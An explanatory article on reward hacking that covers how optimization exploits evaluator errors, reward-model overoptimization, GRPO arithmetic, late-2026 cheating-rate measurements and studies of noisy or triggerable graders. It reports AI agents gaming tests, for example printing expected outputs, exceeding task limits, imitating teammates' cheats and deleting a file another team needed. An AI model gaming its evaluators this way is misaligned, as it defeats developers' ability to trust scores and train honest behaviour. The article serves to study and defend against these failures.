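# Designing AI Evaluators Whose Errors a Policy Cannot Profit From

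## How optimization turns an evaluator's errors into reward

Developers train large AI models partly by scoring their outputs. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes an answer to a prompt. A second system, called the *evaluator*, gives the answer a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Mathematically, the policy is a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that assigns a probability to every output $y$ for a given prompt $x$. Training needs many scores and human judgements are expensive, so the evaluator is usually a program or another AI model, and it sometimes gives a bad answer a high score.

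A *reward model* is an evaluator trained on human or AI preferences to give any output a numerical score. A *grader* checks whether an output is correct or meets a stated criterion. Examples include a suite of software tests and a language model that compares an essay with a marking scheme. A *monitor* flags unwanted behaviour, such as an attempt to read hidden tests. If developers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flags something, its mistakes affect training just as a grader's do.

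The *true reward* $r(x,y)$ is the score the designer would give with full knowledge, and the *proxy reward* $\hat r(x,y)$ is the score the evaluator actually gives. The evaluator's error is $e(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)$. Training raises $\hat r$, but it raises $r$ only to the extent that the two increase together. A policy is *reward hacking* when it gains proxy reward in ways that do not increase the true reward. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the problem as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

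*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells OpenAI's account of a fairly harmless case. OpenAI had built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" persona, but it scored outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above similar outputs that didn't. The policy learned to mention goblins, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on the resulting outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up fixated on creatures. Exploiting the error was worth learning because the policy could mention creatures in almost any conversation.

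### Fitting a reward model to preference pairs

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains its steps for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers written by people. This produces a competent starting policy, which later serves as the *reference policy*, the trusted distribution of outputs with which developers compare the trained policy. Developers then show annotators two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better, since people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

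The Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into numbers. It assumes that the chance of preferring one output depends only on the gap between the two scores. With $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the other,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The network that computes $\hat r$ is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer is changed to output a single number. Fitting adjusts its parameters to maximize the average of $\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded pairs. Each step raises the preferred output's score relative to the other's, most strongly for pairs that the network currently ranks in the wrong order.

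Liu and colleagues give an example in which someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer, more hedged and more polite. This comparison alone doesn't show which of those properties led to the preference. Other pairs are needed to separate them, and if the data contain few such pairs, the reward model may learn to reward length or hedging in a way that no annotator intended.

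### How training uses the score

*Best-of-N* samples $N$ outputs for a prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Its usual objective for language models is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big],$$

where the second term charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy and $\tau$ sets the price. In practice the algorithm samples outputs, scores them, and then raises the probability of those that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, also limits how far one update can move the policy from the previous one.

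An algorithm needs some standard for "better than expected". Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, takes it from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. The policy writes a group of $G$ outputs, and output $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{\hat r_i-\operatorname{mean}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_G)}.$$

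Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a hard programming task, and the grader gives 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. Three honest attempts fail. The fourth passes because it recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Subtracting the mean score (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the cheat an advantage of about +1.73 and each honest attempt −0.58. The update makes the cheat more likely and the honest attempts less likely. Now suppose the task is easy and the three honest attempts pass too. All four scores are 1, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't reinforce the cheat, even though its score is still undeserved.

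### The optimizer's curse

Selection can inflate scores even when an evaluator has no bias. Suppose $N$ outputs have exactly the same true value, and the evaluator scores each with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A randomly chosen output has an expected error of zero, but the highest-scoring output has a positive expected error because it is the one with the largest error.

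| Outputs sampled ($N$) | Winner's expected overrating | Expected gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, writing about business decisions. A manager who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The expected overestimate grows slowly with the number of projects $N$, roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, but it has no upper limit if the errors are unbounded.

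Real outputs differ in true value, and then selection does some good as well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how the winner's score divides. If true value $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normal, both with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

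With both variances equal to 1, the best of 100 outputs has an expected score of about 3.55, half of which, 1.77, is true quality. A perfect evaluator would select an output with an expected quality of 2.51. The noise makes selection less effective, but independent normal error alone cannot make optimization harmful, because a higher score still means a better output on average, however large $N$ becomes.

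A policy cannot learn to exploit an evaluator's error that is drawn at random each time an output is scored. An output that was overrated once is no more likely to be overrated next time, and the errors average out over many updates. A trained reward model, however, gives the same text the same score every time and tends to make similar errors on similar texts, so one overrated output can lead the policy to many others like it.

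### What happens when optimization continues

OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the result with GPT-3-era models. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and defined its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-N and PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

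The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, the square root of its divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N that divergence follows directly from the sample size, as $\ln N-(N-1)/N$. With gold reward set to zero at the start, the fitted forms are

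$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the early improvement and $\beta$ governs how quickly overrated outputs cancel it. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Both formulas are empirical fits, chosen after trying several forms, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples up to $N=1{,}000$, then confirmed that it held at $N=60{,}000$.

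More preference data and larger reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. In reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ could fit every size of reward model while $\beta$ changed, which suggests that a larger reward model mostly delays the decline in gold reward and does little for the initial rise. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

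The fall in gold reward matters more than the gap between gold and proxy reward. Under the independent-noise formula, gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy, so the errors in these reward models must have had some other structure, such as growing larger on the kind of output that optimization favours. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word *overoptimization* only for this regime, where true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases. It also notes that the same rise and fall occurs when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

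The numerical coefficients are now outdated. The policies were small and only wrote text, and the gold standard was a neural network without a human judge's inconsistency. Today's policies often act as agents, using tools over many steps, and they can tamper with the systems that score them.

### How common reward hacking is in late 2026

The broadest recent measurement is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security firm launched at the start of December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus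 5.5, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5, 16.6% to 44.1% for the four open-weight models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The newest models from the two leading companies cheat far less on this test. The order among the best of them is uncertain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that uncertainty is too small to account for the gap to 62.8%. Gray Swan also counts bad behaviour other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a file that another team still needed, which is bad behaviour but not obviously an exploit of an evaluator.

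Rates from other settings are higher. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tasks in which models search for a hidden string of text within set limits. All five models tested broke the limits, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on teams of agents from six frontier models. When the instructions promised acceptance for any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could have seen a teammate do it. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat win acceptance, 94% cheated.

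None of these numbers is a fixed property of a model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that checks the work. According to Rogero, the paper found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions. Rogero also finds the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. A low cheating rate after training does not show that the evaluators used in training had no exploitable errors, because developers may only have found and closed the loopholes that resemble the ones in the test.

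### When an error is unprofitable

No evaluator will be free of errors, so accuracy alone is the wrong target. A more useful criterion is whether an error is *unprofitable*, meaning that no policy that training can reach gains by producing it more often. An *exploitable* error is an overrating that some reachable policy does gain by producing more often.

To see what the criterion requires, suppose a policy shifts a small share of its probability from the outputs it now produces, $D$, to a set of overrated outputs, $E$. Leave any divergence penalty aside. Write $r_D$ and $r_E$ for the average true rewards of the two sets and $e_D$ and $e_E$ for their average errors. The policy's proxy reward goes up exactly when

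$$e_E-e_D \;>\; r_D-r_E.$$

An evaluator's error raises the policy's reward when the extra overrating exceeds the true value the policy gives up. Suppose a cheat has a true value of 0 and a score of 0.8. If the policy's honest solutions are worth 1 and score 1, switching to the cheat lowers its score by 0.2, so the large overrating does no damage. On a harder task, where its honest attempts are worth 0.2 and score 0.2, the same cheat raises its score by 0.6. Training will include hard tasks, so the policy can exploit the error. This fits Thaman's finding about harder variants, and it means that testing an evaluator only on problems a policy can already solve will miss errors that raise reward.

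Lowering all of an overly generous evaluator's scores by a constant $c$ does not make its errors harder to exploit. Both $e_E$ and $e_D$ fall by $c$, so their difference in the inequality stays the same. The change has no effect on any procedure described above. Best-of-N picks the same winner because the ranking is the same. In GRPO, the group mean falls by $c$ along with each score, so the advantages do not change. The reinforcement learning objective falls by $c$ for every policy, so the same policy remains the best. Preference data cannot determine the constant, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. Gao and colleagues used this freedom to shift each reward model so that the initial policy's average score was zero.

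A constant does matter if the policy has an option whose reward does not come from the evaluator, such as declining to answer for a fixed reward of 0. Lowering every other score then makes declining more attractive. But it lowers the scores of honest answers and cheats equally, so a policy that still answers gains as much from cheating as before. To make the cheat on the hard task unprofitable, the evaluator has to lower the cheat's score by at least 0.6 more than it lowers the scores of the honest attempts.

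## Which grading errors a policy can exploit

Many graders return only a yes or a no. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program compares the policy's final answer with an answer key, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Such a grader's errors are either *false accepts*, which reward bad outputs, or *false rejects*, which withhold reward from good ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors and concludes that the damage depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce an error, and much less on how often it occurs.

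### Three kinds of error

An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is truly good or bad. Suppose a test server times out on 5% of correct programs, regardless of how they are written. The policy loses some reward, but it can't avoid the timeouts by changing how it writes code.

A *triggerable* error depends on a feature that the policy can learn to produce or avoid. Gupta and Joshi describe language-model judges that can approve an answer consisting only of a colon. A policy that learns this can reply to every prompt with a colon.

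An *untriggerable* error is also systematic, since the grader repeats it every time, but it depends on details that the policy cannot turn into a general habit. For example, if an answer key lists the wrong answer to one question, the grader will always reject the right one. This mistake does not help the policy earn reward on other questions.

### When random errors only slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to a policy trained with GRPO. Take a single prompt, and let $p$ be the share of the policy's outputs that are bad. The grader accepts good outputs with probability $T$ (the true accept rate) and bad outputs with probability $F$ (the false accept rate). Define

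$$J = T - F,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect grader has $J=1$, and a grader that ignores the output has $J=0$.

The grader's overall accept rate is

$$q(p)=(1-p)\,T+p\,F = T-Jp,$$

and the standard deviation of its 0-or-1 verdicts is $\sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. After GRPO's normalization, a good output in a large group has an average advantage of $(T-q)/\sigma$, and a bad one has $(F-q)/\sigma$. The difference between them is $J/\sigma$.

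The next step turns this difference into a change in the policy. Write $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a parameter that training adjusts. The average update to $z$ is proportional to $-p(1-p)\,J/\sigma$, because an update can only compare good with bad outputs if the policy produces some of each. A small change in $z$ then changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With learning rate $\eta$, the result is

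$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the share of bad outputs shrinks towards zero if $J>0$ and grows towards one if $J<0$. If $J=0$, good and bad outputs earn the same reward on average and the policy drifts. The equation also applies only if the policy sometimes gets the prompt right, since training cannot reinforce an output that never appears.

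Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, so that $J=0.5$, and 80% of the policy's outputs are bad. The grader accepts half of all outputs ($0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.4=0.5$), and 64% of those it accepts are bad. Training still improves the policy, because good outputs have an average advantage of $(0.9-0.5)/0.5=+0.8$ and bad ones $(0.4-0.5)/0.5=-0.2$, a difference of 1.0. With a perfect grader the difference would be 2.5, so the policy learns at 40% of the speed it would with a perfect grader. The slowdown gets worse near the end of training. When only 1% of outputs are bad, the policy learns about a sixth as fast as it would with a perfect grader. If the grader's false accept rate rose to 90%, learning would stop, and above 90% it would reverse.

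Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, to write Python programs. They randomly flipped the verdicts of the real tests and trained five times at each setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. After two passes through the training data, it solved 20.8% with accurate verdicts, 18.6% at $J=0.7$, 13.4% at $J=0$ and 0.16% at $J=-0.1$.

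Rad and colleagues' theory, summarized by the phrase "rate, not fate", is that when $J>0$, noise slows training but does not change the policy it converges to. They give two qualifications. Their runs stopped long before convergence, so they could not observe the final policy. And if training includes a KL divergence penalty, the share of bad outputs settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller $J$ moves that balance point closer to the reference policy, and extra training cannot undo this shift.

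It also matters how errors fall within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Their main experiment inverted every test result in randomly chosen groups. Inverting a group reverses its advantages, so inverting groups with probability $\epsilon < 1/2$ multiplies the average advantage by $1-2\epsilon$ without changing its direction. The average loss was under 1 point with up to 20% of groups inverted and about 2 points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses. At the same rate, errors did more harm when they affected outputs individually. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 when inversion was decided separately for each output and 0.891 when it was decided for whole groups, compared with 0.900 without noise.

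Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though $J=0.4$ predicts only slower learning.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

The $J$ analysis assumes that error rates stay fixed while the policy changes. A triggerable error breaks this assumption, because the policy can raise the false accept rate by producing the trigger more often. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a task whose answers they could check exactly. The policy had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

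They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new questions at each step and four outputs per question. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an accurate grader. Then they added errors to the grader, usually one kind at a time:

- random false accepts or false rejects, at rates of 20% or 50%;
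- false rejects of correct answers that used a common LaTeX bracket, or of correct answers in English;
- false accepts of any answer close enough to the right number;
- false accepts of any output containing a chosen word, either "Certainly" or "python".

| Injected error | Qwen final accuracy | OLMo final accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal |
| Random false accepts, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
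| Random false rejects, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| False reject if the answer has the bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| False accept if within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| False accept if the output has "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| False accept if the output has "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Systematic false rejects caused little lasting harm because the policies learned to avoid them. When the grader rejected answers with the bracket, the policies stopped using it and then improved almost as usual. Even when the grader rejected everything in English, it only delayed improvement longer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

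A plateau occurs when the policy can trigger the error while still doing much of the task correctly. With the loose numerical tolerance, nearly every wrong answer earned full reward by about step 50. All four outputs in a group then usually had the same reward, so learning stalled. Learning also plateaued when the policy could trigger the error by opening with "Certainly". The arithmetic that followed was mostly correct, but improving it would have earned little extra reward.

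The trigger word "python" also changed how the policy answered. The policy wrote Python-like code, which it could not run, and made up an output block containing an arbitrary number. Each reward for the trigger also reinforced this way of answering, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in the clean run.

The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the numerical tolerance by accepting near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This grader made fewer errors at the start but produced a worse policy, especially with OLMo, probably because it trained the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

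They also varied how reliably the trigger worked. When "python" earned the undeserved reward 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen policy headed towards collapse at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than normal. The inequality for exploitable errors may explain these results. A trigger that always works earns 1, which is more than the policy can earn by answering correctly, even after training. A trigger that works half the time earns about 0.5, which beats the policy's initial accuracy of 20%, but the policy soon earns more by answering correctly as its arithmetic improves.

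The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds, two other variants of GRPO and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. These runs all used artificial errors on one arithmetic task, but ordinary graders can produce the same result. Gupta and Joshi report training a policy against a language-model judge that over-rewarded phrases that announce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, training against a judge on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty outputs.

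### Predicting which triggers take over

To explain why one word causes a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. Let $S_t$ be the set of outputs that contain trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that output $y$ would have under a perfect grader. Then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

The value is positive when outputs with the trigger are better than average for their question and negative when they are worse. The other factor is how often the policy produces the trigger before training, because a policy that never produces it never receives the undeserved reward. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so a false accept that had ruined the other models had no effect on it.

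Egashira and colleagues tested both factors with three-word phrases. They estimated each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage from 9,216 outputs of the base model, then trained 51 policies, each with a different phrase as the trigger. They give four examples:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |
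| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |

With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with worse answers, but it was rarer, and training on correct answers eliminated it before the undeserved reward could make it common. The two phrases with positive conditional advantage spread alongside correct answers and led to plateaus.

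Gupta and Joshi combine the two factors into one predictor, conditional advantage times initial frequency, and write that accuracy loss follows this product. The examples show that the product is not a simple scale, because the phrase with a slightly negative product did no harm while both phrases with positive products did. All four examples fit a reading in which the size of the product indicates whether the trigger takes over, and its sign indicates whether training then levels off or collapses. Four cases are too few to establish this, and Egashira and colleagues themselves treat the factors separately.

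The product also leaves out how much undeserved reward the trigger brings. Conditional advantage depends only on true rewards, so it is the same whether a trigger works always or half the time. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless attribute the harmlessness of the half-reliable "python" trigger to a low conditional advantage. To predict whether a policy will exploit a suspected trigger, a designer needs to know how often the policy produces it, how good those outputs really are, and how much undeserved reward they get.

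### Systematic errors that do not spread

Test suites for code often accept wrong programs, and they accept the same ones every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (July 2026) measured how this affects training by comparing two sets of policies, each with five runs of 400 steps. All runs started from the same small coding model and trained on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One set earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a different suite with about 105 tests per task.

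The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the larger suite. Zhang then scored both sets of policies on new tasks with the larger suite. Those trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Zhang also audited all 2,821 rewarded outputs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. About 48% contained code that was actually wrong, while many of the others had failed because of defects in the extra tests.

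The policies did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of false accepts among rewarded programs stayed steady over the 400 steps. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other model families, although one of those experiments could have missed moderate growth. This is partly because a correct program and a false accept in the same group both earn 1, so the update does not favour the wrong one. But in about 12% of groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false accept, so the update reinforced wrong code.

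The weak tests let wrong programs through without teaching the models a general way to cheat, apparently because those programs had no common feature for training to reinforce. On the task that supplied wrong programs most persistently, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another. The untrained models already made the same sorts of mistakes, and Zhang could predict before training where most of the undeserved reward would go by drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both test suites on them.

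Whether a policy can trigger an error depends on the policy as well as the grader. Zhang's policies had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. Gupta and Joshi tested an automated attacker on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. They report that, with repeated attempts, it found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks. A policy with that ability could learn a general habit, such as looking for whatever the tests fail to check. We can therefore infer little from Zhang's result about training today's strongest coding agents on weak tests.

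Wrong answer keys do more damage than weak tests. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on keys containing only wrong answers, and its accuracy ended 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than with correct keys. Weak tests probably do less damage because they still accept most correct programs, so $J$ is usually positive or zero on each task. A wrong key rejects every correct answer and accepts a particular wrong one, which makes $J$ negative on that question even if the average across all questions is positive. The wrong answers had no common trigger, however, and the loss was far smaller than the collapse with "python".

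### Correcting for a known error rate

If errors are random and their rates are known, a simple formula can remove the bias from the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call it the *backward correction*. A good output has an average reward of $T$ and a bad one $F$. Replacing each verdict $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r=\frac{\hat r-F}{T-F}=\frac{\hat r-F}{J}$$

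moves these averages to exactly 1 and 0. For the grader with 90% true accepts and 40% false accepts, an accepted output now earns $(1-0.4)/0.5=1.2$ and a rejected one earns $-0.8$. A good output averages $0.9\times1.2-0.1\times0.8=1$, and a bad one averages $0.4\times1.2-0.6\times0.8=0$.

Dividing by $J$ magnifies the random variation along with the signal, so at $J=0.1$ a single verdict moves the reward by 10 points. It adds no information about which outputs are good. GRPO's normalization would also cancel the correction, so developers have to apply it after normalizing. Egashira and colleagues describe the remaining effect as equivalent to a change in the learning rate.

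Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction*, which needs only the false reject rate. The trainer can estimate that rate by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the grader's rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% in a test with artificial false rejects that depended on the answer's format, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) estimates the probabilities of false accepts and false rejects and corrects for both. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

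These methods cannot stop a policy from using a trigger. Suppose a grader accepts every output containing "python" and judges all others correctly, and its average false accept rate is 5%. The backward correction gives 1 to every accepted output and about −0.05 to every rejected one. The correction depends only on the verdict, so a wrong answer containing "python" still earns as much as a right answer. The estimated rate also becomes outdated once the policy uses the trigger more often. To remove the advantage, the trainer would need to know the false accept rate for outputs containing "python", and a trainer who knew that would find it simpler to fix the grader.

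The corrections can also fail on errors that the policy cannot trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even when it used the true noise rates. An average rate across questions does not show which questions have a wrong key. None of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed tested either correction against a false accept that the policy could exploit.

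### Whether a grader should reject when unsure

When a policy can trigger a grader's errors, the evidence favours a grader that errs towards rejecting. A policy can profit from a false accept by repeating the wrong answer, but it can profit from a false reject only by finding another correct answer. Consistent with this, Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false rejects delayed learning, while systematic false accepts that the policy could easily trigger led to plateaus or collapse.

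Whether random false accepts or random false rejects do more harm depends on how well the policy is doing. Rad and colleagues compared two graders with $J=0.3$. A grader that rejected 70% of good outputs and made no false accepts led to 16.0% accuracy, while one that accepted 70% of bad outputs and made no false rejects led to 14.6%. They conclude that false accepts are the more dangerous error. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. When they trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, false rejects lowered accuracy faster than false accepts. Drawing more outputs per prompt did not close the gap with accurate grading, which also goes against "rate, not fate".

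Rad and colleagues' equation may reconcile these findings. At equal $J$, the speed of learning depends on $\sigma(p)$, and swapping the two error rates changes which stage of training has the smaller $\sigma$. The table shows the difference in average advantage between good and bad outputs for the grader in the earlier example, with its original error rates and with the two rates swapped.

| Share of bad outputs | Perfect grader | 90% true accepts, 40% false accepts | 60% true accepts, 10% false accepts |
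|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

False rejects do less harm than false accepts while most outputs are bad, and more harm once most are good. The two do equal harm when exactly 50% of outputs are good. Rad and colleagues' policy solved only about 13% of problems at the start, so it spent its training where false accepts do more harm. They instead link their result to the last stage of learning, but their formulas imply that false rejects do more harm at that stage. The share of bad outputs eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false rejects, but only in proportion to $1/t$ with them.

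The same effect may explain Mitsuhashi and colleagues' result if their models were already solving most of the school problems. Egashira and colleagues' data only partly fit this explanation. OLMo, which approaches 90% accuracy on their task, lost more from random false rejects at 50% than from random false accepts, but Qwen lost slightly more from false accepts.

Another comparison, by Plesner and colleagues, often appears in this dispute but does not settle it. They trained policies with two language-model judges, and the best score was 0.704 with the smaller judge and 0.871 with the larger. Both judges accepted over 90% of good outputs, but the smaller had lower *precision*, meaning that a smaller share of the outputs it accepted were good. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to put precision first, but the paper's current text states that the comparison does not isolate an effect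 of precision. There was one run per judge, each judge scored a different policy's outputs, and precision falls by itself when a policy gets worse. Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false accept and false reject rates, but each error applied to a whole group at once. Either kind of error alone gives every output in the group the same reward and removes the signal, so the experiment could not distinguish their effects.

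False rejects also do harm that the equation for large groups omits. Real groups are small, and a policy learns nothing from a group with no accepted outputs. If a policy solves a problem one time in eight, a perfect grader accepts nothing in 34% of groups of eight. An otherwise perfect grader that rejects 70% of correct answers accepts nothing in 74% of them.

Rule-based mathematics graders often reject correct answers. Cai and colleagues give the example of a grader that rejects 12/36 because the key lists 1/3. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied the problem in a large mathematics dataset, and Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in their audit were correct. Xu, Li and colleagues also found that false rejects during training reduced the share of prompts with both accepted and rejected outputs, which are the only prompts that produce a learning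 signal. Their remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks answers the rule-based grader rejects. They report that it speeds up learning and raises pass rates by up to 10%. They do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, so it is unclear whether a policy could learn to exploit it.

False rejects can even make cheating score higher than honest work. Suppose honest outputs score 1 and a cheat scores 0.8. If the grader rejects 30% of correct outputs at random, honest work averages only 0.7, which is less than the cheat. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded "Certainly" and also rejected English outputs. OLMo collapsed completely, although rewarding "Certainly" alone had only caused a plateau. Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing the word.

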